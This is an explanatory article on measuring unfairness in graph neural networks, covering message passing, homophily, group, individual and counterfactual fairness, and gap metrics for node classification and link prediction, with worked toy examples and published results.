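# Measuring unfairness in graph neural networks: group, individual and counterfactual metrics and their dependence on graph structure

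## How graph neural networks predict, and three meanings of fairness

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in which items connect to one another, such as people and their friends, firms and their suppliers, or research papers and the papers they cite. It makes a prediction about an item by combining that item's characteristics with those of its neighbours. Companies use GNNs to spot fraud in payment networks, suggest contacts on social media and judge who will repay a loan. Fairness researchers study whether the predictions disadvantage some people by gender, age, ethnicity or similar traits, and try to measure the difference. Most of their measures come from ordinary machine learning, where each person is a separate row in a table. In a graph the rows depend on each other, so the value of a measure can change when only the connections change.

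In lending, for example, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), all at the Chinese company Ant Group, built a model that predicts which users of an online finance platform will fail to repay, described in *Financial Default Prediction via Motif-preserving Graph Neural Network with Curriculum Learning*. Many applicants are new and have almost no loan history, so the researchers added information about who their friends and trading partners are and whom they exchange money with. The larger of the two loan datasets covers about a billion users and 3.2 billion connections. Each user's record includes gender, age, past loans and behaviour on the platform, such as log-in frequency.

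The connections help a lot in predicting default. In a sample of about a million users, the trading partners of people who defaulted on a consumption loan had a default rate 8.9 times that of the trading partners of people who repaid. For friends the ratio was 4.1. XGBoost, a standard method that used only the users' own records, reached an AUC of 0.781 on these loans. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random repayer.) A simple GNN reached 0.808 and the researchers' own model 0.823. They also reported KS, a related measure of how well the scores separate the two kinds of borrower. Neither AUC nor KS compares results for women and men, or for young and old borrowers. Such a model can also give a worse score to a borrower who has never missed a payment because of the people she is connected to.

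Lenders used social data before they used GNNs. In 2014 a startup called Lenddo was rating loan applicants in the Philippines, Colombia and Mexico from such data, according to Fortune's *Can this tiny startup be the definitive lender* (2014). More recently, *DefaultGNN* (2026) applied a GNN to records of which firms buy from which, and tested the scores with a licensed credit rating agency on 1.17 million companies and 197,000 sole proprietors. In simulated approvals, adding these scores to the agency's existing ones let more firms qualify without raising the risk of the loan portfolio. The European Union's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, does not count social networks as an external source of information about a borrower, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023).

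### The parts of a graph

Six invented borrowers are enough to show how such a model works.

| Borrower | Gender | Missed payments | Outcome | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | 0 | repaid | Bea, Cleo, Dan |
| Bea | woman | 0 | repaid | Ana, Cleo |
| Cleo | woman | 4 | defaulted | Ana, Bea, Finn |
| Dan | man | 2 | repaid | Ana, Eli, Finn |
| Eli | man | 3 | defaulted | Dan, Finn |
| Finn | man | 5 | defaulted | Cleo, Dan, Eli |

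Each borrower is a node, and each of the eight connections between them is an edge. A node's features are what the lender knows about the borrower, here the number of missed payments. The label is the outcome that the model should predict. Gender is the sensitive attribute, written s, which defines the groups whose treatment is compared. Some attributes, such as race and gender, count as sensitive by law. Others count as sensitive because people prefer to keep them private, and *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives age and occupation on social networks as examples.

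### One round of message passing

Nearly all GNNs work by message passing, also called aggregation. Each node has a representation, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. In each round, every node combines its neighbours' current representations with its own and passes the result through a small learned transformation. All nodes do this at once, with the same learned weights.

The most common simple version is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. For a node v with d_v neighbours, one round is

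$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here h_v is the representation of v after l rounds, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, W is a matrix of weights that the model learns, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum includes v itself, as if each node had an edge to itself, which is why the denominator has a "+1". Kipf and Welling write the formula for all nodes at once as H^(l+1) = σ(Â H^(l) W^(l)), where the matrix Â contains the fractions from the formula and has a zero wherever two nodes share no edge.

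Leave out W and σ and the arithmetic for Ana is short. She has three contacts, so her own weight is 1/√(4·4) = 0.25. Cleo and Dan also have three contacts each and get 0.25. Bea has two and gets 1/√(4·3), about 0.29. Ana's missed payments go from 0 to 0.25·0 + 0.29·0 + 0.25·4 + 0.25·2 = 1.5. Had Cleo had fifteen contacts instead of three, her weight would have dropped to 0.125 and Ana's value to 1.0. A GCN therefore takes a degree-weighted average, in which well-connected neighbours count for less. (The weights need not add up to exactly one, so "average" is slightly loose.)

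A second round repeats the step on the new values. Dan's representation now includes information from Eli and Finn, so Ana receives it through Dan although she knows neither man. After two rounds, all six borrowers have influenced Ana's prediction. In general, k rounds let a person's prediction draw on everyone within k steps. Kipf and Welling's standard model uses two rounds, which can draw on up to 10,000 others if each person has 100 contacts.

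If Â is replaced with a matrix that limits each node to its own features, the GCN becomes a plain neural network. Researchers call this network the MLP (multilayer perceptron) baseline and use it to find out how much the edges contribute. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports scores of 0.56 for the plain two-layer network and 0.80 for the two-layer GCN. The same comparison works for unfairness, because the edges can't have caused a gap between groups that the MLP baseline also produces.

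### Predicting nodes and predicting links

A GNN that predicts repayment performs node classification, which means it turns the final representation of one node into a label. Training usually needs labels for only a few nodes. In Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers on seven topics, the model was trained with labels for 20 papers per topic, about 5% of the total. Training also used the features and citations of all the other papers, including those in the test set. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, call this the transductive setting and contrast it with the inductive setting, where the test nodes are new to the model.

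Link prediction uses the representations of two nodes to estimate whether an edge between them exists or should exist. Friend suggestions work this way, and so can a recommender that matches people with jobs. The model scores pairs of nodes, and a pair does not have a gender as a person does. Links are instead classified as intra-group, joining two members of the same group, or inter-group, joining members of different groups, so link prediction needs its own fairness measures.

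### Homophily

The difference between a node's own value and the average over its neighbours depends on which nodes it is connected to. Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to connect, and three versions of it matter for fairness.

Label homophily is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label (*Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, 2020). Four of the eight edges among the six borrowers do so (Ana–Bea, Ana–Dan, Cleo–Finn and Eli–Finn), so label homophily is 0.5. Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that join nodes with the same sensitive attribute. Only Ana–Dan and Cleo–Finn join a woman and a man, so it is 6/8 = 0.75. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) treats sensitive homophily as a measure of bias in the graph itself, before anyone trains a model.

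Both figures describe the whole graph and can hide large differences within it. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines local homophily as the same share computed over one node's edges. Two of Ana's three contacts repaid as she did, so her local label homophily is 2/3. Cleo defaulted, as did one of her three contacts, so hers is 1/3. The same calculation for gender gives 1 for Bea, who knows only women, and 2/3 for Ana.

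A raw share is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. If members of one group hold 90% of all connections, random wiring already produces a sensitive homophily of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. *Graph Neural Convection-Diffusion with Heterophily* (2023) corrects for this in labels with (h − c)/(1 − c), where h is the raw share and c is the share expected by chance. To get c, square each class's fraction of all connections and add the squares. In the small network, women and men each hold half the connections, so c is 0.5 and the corrected sensitive homophily is 0.5. For the labels, c is also 0.5 and the corrected value is zero, so knowing that two of these borrowers are in contact does not help predict whether their outcomes match. Chen and colleagues list the same correction as the assortativity coefficient, but they mistakenly read zero as meaning that every edge crosses between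 groups. By their own formula, it means mixing at the chance rate.

### Group, individual and counterfactual fairness

The three meanings of fairness that researchers have carried over to graphs all predate that work.

Group fairness compares rates between groups. Statistical parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions, such as loan approvals, at the same rate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) argues that this is insufficient, because a lender can match the rates while deliberately approving members of one group who are unlikely to repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups.

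Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. They assume a task-specific measure of distance between any two people, and require that the two people's chances of each outcome differ by no more than that distance. The definition therefore depends on the choice of distance measure, which they wanted to be public and expected a regulator or civil rights organisation to supply.

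Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership influences changed accordingly. Checking this requires a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of the data, and the result is only as good as that model.

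These definitions disagree even about a model that predicts every default correctly. Such a model always satisfies equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues count in favour of their definition. It violates statistical parity if the two groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that repays. It can also violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which a prejudiced employer turns away members of one group, who then default more often because they lack jobs. Accurate predictions in that world reproduce the effects of the prejudice. Whether the model is individually fair depends on whether the chosen distance puts future defaulters far from future repayers.

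### What a graph does to measurement

All three definitions assume, at least tacitly, that a person's prediction concerns only that person. Zhang (2022), in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, points out that in a graph, knowing about one individual gives information about others. Message passing then makes their predictions depend on each other. If Dan's missed payments rise from two to six, Ana's average after one round rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and Eli's and Finn's averages also rise. After two rounds, the change has affected all six borrowers.

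This affects how far one can trust a measured gap. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because, with reasonably balanced groups, samples give very accurate estimates of the necessary rates. That is sound when every test case is a separate draw. A thousand test borrowers who share a handful of contacts provide less evidence than a thousand strangers, and an error about one of those contacts can push many predictions the same way, perhaps mostly within one group. The usual margins of error will then tend to be too narrow. It is also unclear what the counterfactual question covers, since changing Dan's gender might alter Ana's prediction as well as his own.

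Researchers knew before they studied fairness on graphs that deleting the sensitive attribute from the features is a weak remedy for unfairness. Kusner and colleagues call this remedy fairness through unawareness. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that does not use race but charges more for red cars still overcharges members of that race.

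Chen and colleagues note that a graph's edges also encode the sensitive attribute when most of a node's neighbours share that node's value. If the gender of any one of the six borrowers were hidden, guessing it from the majority of that person's contacts would give the right answer in all six cases.

Even if gender is removed from the data, a GNN can still pick it up from a feature that correlates with it. Say a shopping habit matches a person's gender 70% of the time. If a woman has four contacts, all women, the majority among her own habit and theirs indicates the right gender about 84% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Averaging over neighbours reduces the noise and keeps the signal. With two equal groups and a sensitive homophily of 0.5, the contacts would add nothing, because half of them would be men. The experiments in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence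 of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) support this on synthetic data. When sensitive homophily was high, GNNs designed for homophilous graphs kept large gaps between the groups in both statistical parity and equal opportunity, even when the features encoded the sensitive attribute only weakly.

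## Statistical parity and equal opportunity for nodes

Two groups almost never receive positive predictions at exactly the same rate, so researchers report how far apart the rates are. The statistical parity gap, ΔSP, compares all members of the two groups. The equal opportunity gap, ΔEO, compares only the members whose true label is positive. For group s, which is 0 or 1, let r_s be the share of its nodes for which the model predicts 1. Let t_s be the same share among only those nodes whose true label is 1, which is the group's true positive rate. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, give the usual formulas, which in this notation are

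$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1|$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_0 - t_1|$$

Both gaps run from 0 (no gap) to 1. Many papers multiply them by 100, so that a gap of 0.25 appears as 25.

A researcher estimates the gaps by running the trained model on the whole graph and counting predictions for the test nodes only. ΔSP is the difference between the two groups in the share of test nodes predicted positive. ΔEO is the same difference among test nodes whose true label is 1. Computing ΔEO requires the true outcomes, which a lender, for example, learns only for people it lent to. ΔEO also uses fewer nodes, so chance affects it more.

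The formulas for statistical parity and equal opportunity don't include the graph's edges. Edges affect the two gaps only through the model's predictions, but changing them can move a gap all the way from 0 to 1.

### Eight nodes and three sets of edges

Take two groups of four nodes, and a model that replaces each node's feature with the plain average of its own feature and its neighbours' features. The model predicts 1 if the result is at least 0.5. (On the three graphs below, one round of a GCN without W and σ gives the same averages.)

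| Node | True label | Feature | Average, edges inside each group | Average, all eight connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| A4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.54 |
| B2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.54 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.54 |
| B4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.54 |

With no edges, the model uses the features as they are. It predicts 1 for three of the four nodes in group A and two of the four in group B, so ΔSP is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. All four nodes with a true label of 1 get a positive prediction, so ΔEO is 0. Seven of the eight predictions are correct.

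If we now connect every node to all the others in its own group, each node's value becomes its group's mean, 0.6 for A and 0.475 for B. The threshold lies between these means, so every node in A gets a 1 and every node in B gets a 0. Both gaps are now 1, the worst possible value, and only four predictions are correct.

If all eight nodes are connected to each other, every value becomes 0.54 and every prediction is 1. Both gaps are then 0, so the model is perfectly fair by either measure, although it is still wrong about half the nodes.

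The features, labels, groups and threshold are the same in all three cases. Real graphs are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why a gap measured on a GNN depends on both the model and the graph.

### What each gap leaves out

ΔSP does not use the true labels, so a lender can match approval rates across groups by approving the wrong people, as Dwork and colleagues point out. For example, if a model approves A1 and A2, who deserve approval, and B3 and B4, who do not, ΔSP is 0 and ΔEO is 1.

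ΔEO excludes nodes whose true label is 0. In the example without edges, the model wrongly approves A3 but nobody in B. The false positive rates are therefore 0.5 for A and 0 for B, but ΔEO is still 0. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion that Chen and colleagues list, also compares false positive rates and would reflect this difference.

Because both formulas take an absolute value, they also don't show which group is ahead. Both give 0 when a model makes no positive predictions, so a gap of zero means little without the model's accuracy. Qian and colleagues found an example in data on 403 basketball players, where the task was to predict whether a player earns more than the league median and the groups were US and foreign players. They used FairGNN, a GNN trained to keep a second network from guessing the sensitive attribute. When they chose the training epoch by one common rule, the resulting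 version had ΔSP and ΔEO of exactly 0. Its F1 score, a measure of how well a model finds the positive cases, was also 0, so it had not correctly identified any high earners. Its AUC of 79.8 was still the best of the four versions they compared, so it ranked the players well but apparently put all of them below the threshold.

### Base rates and the Sport dataset

Accuracy can also drive ΔSP upwards. Suppose a model has the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f in both groups. In a group with base rate b, it predicts 1 for a share tb + f(1 − b) of the nodes. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

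$$\Delta_{SP} = |t-f| \cdot |b_0-b_1|$$

A perfect classifier has t = 1 and f = 0, so its ΔSP equals the difference in base rates. A model that guesses at random has t = f and a ΔSP of 0. Between these two cases, a better model, meaning one with a larger t − f, has a larger ΔSP.

Qian and colleagues' Sport dataset is an extreme case of unequal base rates. Its nodes are 3,508 professional athletes, its edges are Twitter follows between them, and its features come from each player's tweets. The model has to predict whether a player is in the MLB (baseball) or the NBA (basketball), and the sensitive attribute is race. Baseball players make up 92.3% of the white players (1,627 of 1,763) and 6.8% of the black players (118 of 1,745), so a model that classified every player correctly would have a ΔSP of about 85.5 percentage points.

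The GCN was about 95% accurate, with a ΔSP of 81.13 and a ΔEO of 3.46. The MLP baseline was 67% accurate, with a ΔSP of 30.44 and a ΔEO of 9.00. Using the graph made the predictions far less fair by ΔSP but fairer by ΔEO.

Most of the ΔSP result follows from accuracy. If a model with accuracy a is equally likely to be wrong about any player, then t = a and f = 1 − a, so ΔSP = (2a − 1) × 85.5. The table compares this prediction with what Qian and colleagues measured for four models. NIFTY, like FairGNN, is a method for making GNNs fairer.

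| Model | Accuracy | ΔSP expected from accuracy alone | ΔSP measured | ΔEO measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP baseline | 66.92 | 28.9 | 30.44 | 9.00 |
| NIFTY | 88.95 | 66.6 | 70.21 | 4.12 |
| FairGNN | 94.53 | 76.2 | 78.49 | 2.21 |
| GCN | 95.16 | 77.2 | 81.13 | 3.46 |

The expected values are all within four points of the measured ones, even though the base rates come from the whole dataset and the scores from the test nodes. On this dataset, ranking models from lowest to highest ΔSP is close to ranking them from least to most accurate. No method could bring ΔSP to zero and stay useful, because at least 42% of all predictions must be wrong if both races have the same rate of baseball predictions.

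Whether a ΔSP of 81 is unfair depends on how the predictions are used. If the model only guesses which league an account belongs to, the gap reflects who plays in each league. If a baseball scout used it to decide whom to watch, the model would carry the sport's current racial make-up into the next intake, and the gap would be a sign of unfairness. ΔEO would not detect this problem, because it treats the existing labels as correct. ΔEO is also sensitive to single errors here, because only 118 black players are in baseball and a test set with a quarter of the nodes would contain about 30 of them. Misclassifying one more of them would change the group's true positive rate by more than three points, which is about the size of the GCN's ΔEO.

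### Scores and thresholds

Most models output a probability, which a threshold then turns into a yes or no. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, found that researchers use the name ΔDP (for demographic parity, another name for ΔSP) for two different quantities. One is the thresholded gap defined above. The other is a score-based gap, the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities.

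In the eight-node example, connecting each group internally changes the thresholded gap but not the score-based gap. The score-based gap is 0.6 − 0.475 = 0.125 with or without these edges, because this averaging preserves each group's mean. The thresholded gap rises from 0.25 to 1, but this rise depends on the threshold. With the edges added, any threshold above 0.475 and up to 0.6 gives a gap of 1, and any other threshold gives 0.

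Han and colleagues argue that neither the score-based gap nor the thresholded gap is reliable. The score-based gap can be 0 even when the model treats the groups very differently. In one of their examples, four members of a group get a probability of 0.4 and the fifth gets 0.9, while all six members of the other group get 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model approves one person in five from the first group and everyone from the second. The thresholded gap can be 0 at one threshold and large at another. In their example, one group has probabilities of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. The gap is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and, by the formula, 0.5 at a threshold of 0.6 (they report 0.67).

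The same thing happens with real data. One network was trained to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a penalty on the score-based gap between women and men. That gap fell from 25.9 to 1.3 points, but the thresholded gap fell only from 21.8 to 15.6. Anyone who looked only at the score-based gap would have thought the problem was solved.

Two proposed replacements for the thresholded gap compare whole distributions of scores. ABCC is the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, which equals the thresholded gap averaged over all thresholds. ABPC is the area between the two density curves and ranges from 0 to 2. Either metric is 0 only if the two groups have identical distributions, and then no threshold can produce a gap.

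Even ABCC and ABPC respond differently to the edges among the eight nodes. ABCC is 0.125 both without edges and with each group connected inside itself. ABPC, if only equal scores count as overlapping, rises from 1 to its maximum of 2, because after averaging the groups no longer share any score. In practice one estimates the density curves by smoothing, which changes the exact values. Han and colleagues tested their measures on tabular and image data, not graphs. A lender with a fixed cut-off should still look at the thresholded gap at that cut-off, which is the gap its applicants will experience. ABCC is more useful if the cut-off is likely to move.

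### Several classes, several groups and continuous attributes

When a model chooses among more than two classes, there is no single "positive" prediction to count. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community*, take the difference between the groups' rates for each class, add up the absolute values and halve the total:

$$\Delta_{SP} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |P(\hat{y}=k \mid s=0) - P(\hat{y}=k \mid s=1)|$$

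Here ŷ is the predicted class. The metric gives the share of one group that would need a different prediction for the two groups to have the same distribution of predictions. With two classes, it equals the ordinary ΔSP. It was applied to a graph of more than 30,000 GitHub developers, grouped by whether they live in a developed or a developing country. A GCN that predicted which developers were popular had a ΔSP of 12.5 and a ΔEO of 8.5. An algorithm that sorted the same developers into communities had a ΔSP of 41.9. Its ΔEO could not be computed because there are no true communities to compare with.

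Other researchers average over the classes instead of halving the sum. With two classes this makes no difference. With five classes the average is two fifths of the halved sum and cannot exceed 0.4, so a ΔSP of 10% in a paper that averages would be 25% in a paper that halves the sum.

Having more than two groups raises a similar choice. Chen and colleagues define ΔSP for several groups as the highest group rate minus the lowest. Han and colleagues, for their own measures, compare every pair of groups and average the results. If three groups have approval rates of 50%, 50% and 20%, the highest-minus-lowest rule gives 30 points and the pairwise average gives 20. Adding groups with rates in between does not lower the highest-minus-lowest value, but a single tiny group with an unusual rate can determine it.

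An attribute such as age has no natural groups, so researchers often split it in two. The version of the Credit dataset that Qian and colleagues use divides 30,000 credit card users at the age of 25, which puts people of 26 and 70 in the same group. Han and colleagues discuss an alternative, generalized demographic parity, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It calculates the average prediction at each value of the attribute, measures how far each average is from the overall average, and averages those distances over the population. Few people have exactly the same value, so the average at each value has to include people with nearby values. For two groups of equal size, the result is half the score-based gap.

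### Groups defined by degree

Groups can also be defined by a graph's edges. Liu, Nguyen and Fang (2023), in *On Generalized Degree Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, group nodes by degree, the number of neighbours a node has. They are concerned about newcomers, who tend to have few neighbours. For example, a basketball player with many followers may earn more than an equally good player with few, and a model that learns from these connections can increase that advantage.

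They also define a multi-step degree, which counts the walks of a given length that start at a node. Ana, one of the six borrowers, has a degree of 3. Her two-step degree is 8, the sum of her contacts' degrees, including the walks that lead back to her.

To measure the gap, Liu and colleagues compare the fifth of the test nodes with the highest degree to the fifth with the lowest, leaving out the middle 60%. They compute the class-averaged ΔSP and a ΔEO that compares, for each class, how often the model correctly classifies its members in each group. As a check, they repeat the measurement with the top and bottom 30%. The table gives their results for a GCN on three networks. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages, where the five classes are levels of traffic. EMNLP is a network of conference papers, with two classes based on citations.

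| Dataset | ΔSP, 20% groups | ΔSP, 30% groups | ΔEO, 20% groups | ΔEO, 30% groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 9.68 | 5.95 | 36.08 | 18.00 |
| Squirrel | 13.37 | 10.34 | 27.00 | 22.62 |
| EMNLP | 44.55 | 42.87 | 34.05 | 37.89 |

Chameleon has the largest ΔEO of the three datasets when the groups are the top and bottom 20% of nodes, but the smallest when they are the top and bottom 30%, even though the model and its predictions are the same. The ΔSP column is also misleading, because EMNLP has two classes and the other datasets have five. On Lu and colleagues' scale, Chameleon's 9.68 would be 24.2 and Squirrel's 13.37 would be 33.4, much nearer to EMNLP's 44.55. Despite these problems, *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) still compares top and bottom groups, again with 30% as a second cut-off.

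Chen and colleagues call it problematic to treat degree as a sensitive attribute, though they do not explain why. One reason might be that degree is often legitimately related to the outcome. If pages with many links get more traffic, a perfect classifier would have a large ΔSP between the degree groups, as it would between the races in Sport. Unlike gender, a person's degree also depends on the graph's edges. Adding a friendship can move someone from one degree group to another, so an experiment that edits the graph can change the groups as well as the predictions.

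*Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, uses "structural fairness" for a different requirement, that the model be about as accurate for a person with few connections as for a celebrity with many. A model that meets it can still predict more traffic for well-linked pages, as long as it is no less accurate for the others. GNNs tend to fail this test because low-degree nodes receive less information in message passing. Dong and colleagues also attribute the failure to high-degree nodes having more influence on the weights during training. Liu and colleagues' ΔEO is closer to this requirement than their ΔSP, since it compares how often the model is right.

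### Measuring without group labels

All these measures require knowing which group each node belongs to. This information is often unavailable, partly because privacy law restricts the collection of data on attributes such as race and religion. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called GradDist for such cases.

GradDist uses the training nodes that the model gets wrong. For each of them one takes the gradient, which indicates how strongly that node's error would push the model to change. One smooths these numbers into a density curve and finds its two highest peaks, g₁ and g₂. GradDist is the distance between the peaks, divided by the range of all the gradients:

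$$\text{GradDist} = \frac{|g_1 - g_2|}{g_{max} - g_{min}}$$

If the model learns differently about two groups, their gradients should form separate clusters that are detectable without group labels. Zhu and colleagues first tested this idea with the labels available. On seven synthetic graphs of 5,000 nodes with increasing bias, the difference between the groups' average gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with ΔSP.

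They then tested GradDist on three series of seven synthetic graphs. In one series they varied how unevenly the groups were spread over the two classes, in another how strongly the features differed by group, and in the third how densely nodes connected within their own community. The correlations between GradDist and the varied setting were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.89, respectively. The rank correlations imply that GradDist ordered 17 of the 21 pairs of graphs correctly in both the class and community series, and 20 of 21 in the feature series. That is a good result for a measure that does not use the labels. But they compared GradDist with the settings, not with ΔSP or ΔEO, and they report no such test on real data.

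Zhu and colleagues report mixed results for real gradients. On German, a dataset of bank clients grouped by gender, the two groups' gradients hardly overlapped. On Pokec-z, part of a Slovak social network with users grouped by region, they overlapped completely, so GradDist would find no group difference there, even though a GCN had a ΔSP of 8.2. Zhu and colleagues also limit GradDist to attributes with two values. Two peaks need not come from two demographic groups, since wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals might form separate clusters.

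GradDist also requires the model to make mistakes, because it is calculated from the gradients of misclassified nodes. A model that classified every player in Sport correctly would have a ΔSP of 86, but its GradDist could not be calculated.

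## Group fairness measures for predicted links

Fairness measures for link prediction compare groups of node pairs, usually intra-group and inter-group pairs. In *On Dyadic Fairness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) call a link predictor fair if its scores do not depend on whether a pair is intra-group or inter-group. They worried that a recommender might mostly suggest people of a user's own religion or ethnic group and so further separate the groups over time.

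This criterion, dyadic parity, is statistical parity with pairs (dyads) in place of people. For a model that answers yes or no for each pair of people u and v, the dyadic gap is

$$\Delta_{dyadic} = |P(\hat{y}_{uv}=1 \mid s_u = s_v) - P(\hat{y}_{uv}=1 \mid s_u \neq s_v)|$$

*All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Laclau, Redko and colleagues, 2020) defines parity in this yes-or-no form and also uses the ratio of the two rates, which is 1 when the rates are equal. Li and colleagues compare average scores instead, and prove that the gap between them is small if the two groups have similar average representations. As with nodes, a gap of 0 in average scores does not guarantee a gap of 0 in yes-or-no predictions.

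Equal opportunity can also be measured for predicted links, by comparing only the pairs that really have a link. Li and colleagues tested a standard GNN for link prediction on UNC28, a university's social network of 4,018 people grouped by gender. The average scores of intra-group and inter-group pairs differed by 2.2 points, but the false negative rates (the shares of real friendships the model missed) differed by 7.6 points. Their method, FairAdj, which adjusts the weights of existing edges, reduced these gaps to 1.5 and 2.8 points and lowered the AUC from 87.6 to 87.0.

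### The choice of test pairs

The dyadic gap depends on base rates, as ΔSP does for nodes, but for links the base rates depend on which pairs the researcher tests. Li and colleagues report figures for Cora, the network of 2,708 research papers, with a paper's topic as the sensitive attribute. A citation joins 0.651% of the pairs on the same topic and 0.033% of the pairs on different topics. A model that predicted every citation correctly would have a dyadic gap of 0.6 percentage points if the test covered all 3.7 million pairs.

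Researchers rarely test a model on all pairs of nodes. They usually hide some real edges and mix them with a sample of unconnected pairs, often equally many. In Cora, about 82% of randomly chosen unconnected pairs are papers on different topics, but only 19% of citations are between such papers. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 82% of the intra-group pairs and 19% of the inter-group pairs would therefore be real citations. A perfect model would predict links at those same rates, a gap of about 63 points.

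If a researcher instead chooses the unconnected pairs to match the edges' mix of link types, half the pairs of each type are real links and the perfect model's gap is 0. The ratio of the two rates also varies, and would be 0.05, 0.23 and 1 in the three tests. Two papers' dyadic gaps are therefore comparable only if their test pairs were chosen in the same way.

### Three ways to group links

Dyadic parity puts links between two men and links between two women into one group. *FairDrop* (Spinelli et al., 2021) calls this the mixed grouping and compares it with two finer ones. In the group version, each link counts twice, once for the group of each person it joins. In the sub-group version, each combination of groups is a separate link type, so two groups give three types and seven groups give 28. For each version, the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest.

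In an invented test with 100 pairs of each type, a model predicts links for 90 man–man pairs, 10 woman–woman pairs and 50 man–woman pairs.

| Grouping | Rates compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | intra-group 100/200, inter-group 50/100 | 0 |
| Group | men 230/300, women 70/300 | 0.53 |
| Sub-group | man–man 0.9, woman–woman 0.1, man–woman 0.5 | 0.8 |

The model is perfectly fair by dyadic parity, although it is nine times as likely to link two men as two women.

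The choice of grouping also affects results on real data. Spinelli and colleagues trained a GCN on a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and seven topics. The GCN's gap was 53.5 points with the mixed grouping, 13.6 with the group version and 88.3 with the sub-group version. FairAdj, in its stronger setting, lowered the mixed gap to 32.3, the lowest of the eight models they compared, but raised the group gap to 23.0, the highest.

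The sub-group gap is the most detailed measure but also the most fragile, because it depends only on the highest and lowest of the 28 rates. Spinelli and colleagues also report an equalized odds gap, which for the GCN was 100 points with this grouping, the largest possible value. This is probably because some topic combinations have only a handful of test pairs, so their rates can easily be 0 or 100%.

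### Two objections to dyadic parity

Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) object in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* that dyadic parity merges subgroups, as in the example with 90, 10 and 50 predicted links. A recommender on a professional network could keep suggesting men to men and rarely suggest women to women, and the dyadic gap would not show it.

The gap can be exactly 0 while the three rates differ only if one group's internal rate is above the inter-group rate and the other's is below it. Laclau and colleagues assume in their analysis that both internal rates are at least as high as the inter-group rate, because similar people tend to connect. Under that assumption, a gap of exactly 0 means that all three rates are equal.

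A small dyadic gap can hide a large difference between groups when one group is small. If a minority makes up 10% of a network, pairs within the minority are about 1% of all pairs and 1.2% of intra-group pairs. Suppose a model predicts links for 10% of majority pairs, 10% of inter-group pairs and 92% of minority pairs. The intra-group and inter-group link rates then differ by only 1 point, although the rates for minority and majority pairs differ by 82 points.

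Another objection is that the dyadic gap does not depend on order. A recommender ranks pairs by score, and people pay most attention to the top of a list. Reordering the recommended pairs does not change the rates, so the dyadic gap is the same whether the inter-group pairs are at the top or the bottom. A further weakness of the score-based gap is that it is close to 0 when all the scores on a list are similar, even if nearly all the pairs are intra-group.

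### NDKL step by step

Mattos and colleagues propose measuring fairness with normalized discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence (NDKL), which Geyik and colleagues introduced in 2019 for ranking job candidates. NDKL compares the mix of link types at the top of a ranking with a target mix, π, which Mattos and colleagues set to the mix among the graph's existing edges.

For each position k, one finds the share of each link type among the top k pairs, written π̂_k. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D then gives the distance between this mix and the target. It is 0 if they match and grows as they differ. NDKL is the weighted average of these divergences over all K positions, with a weight of 1/log₂(k+1), so early positions count most:

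$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\, D(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

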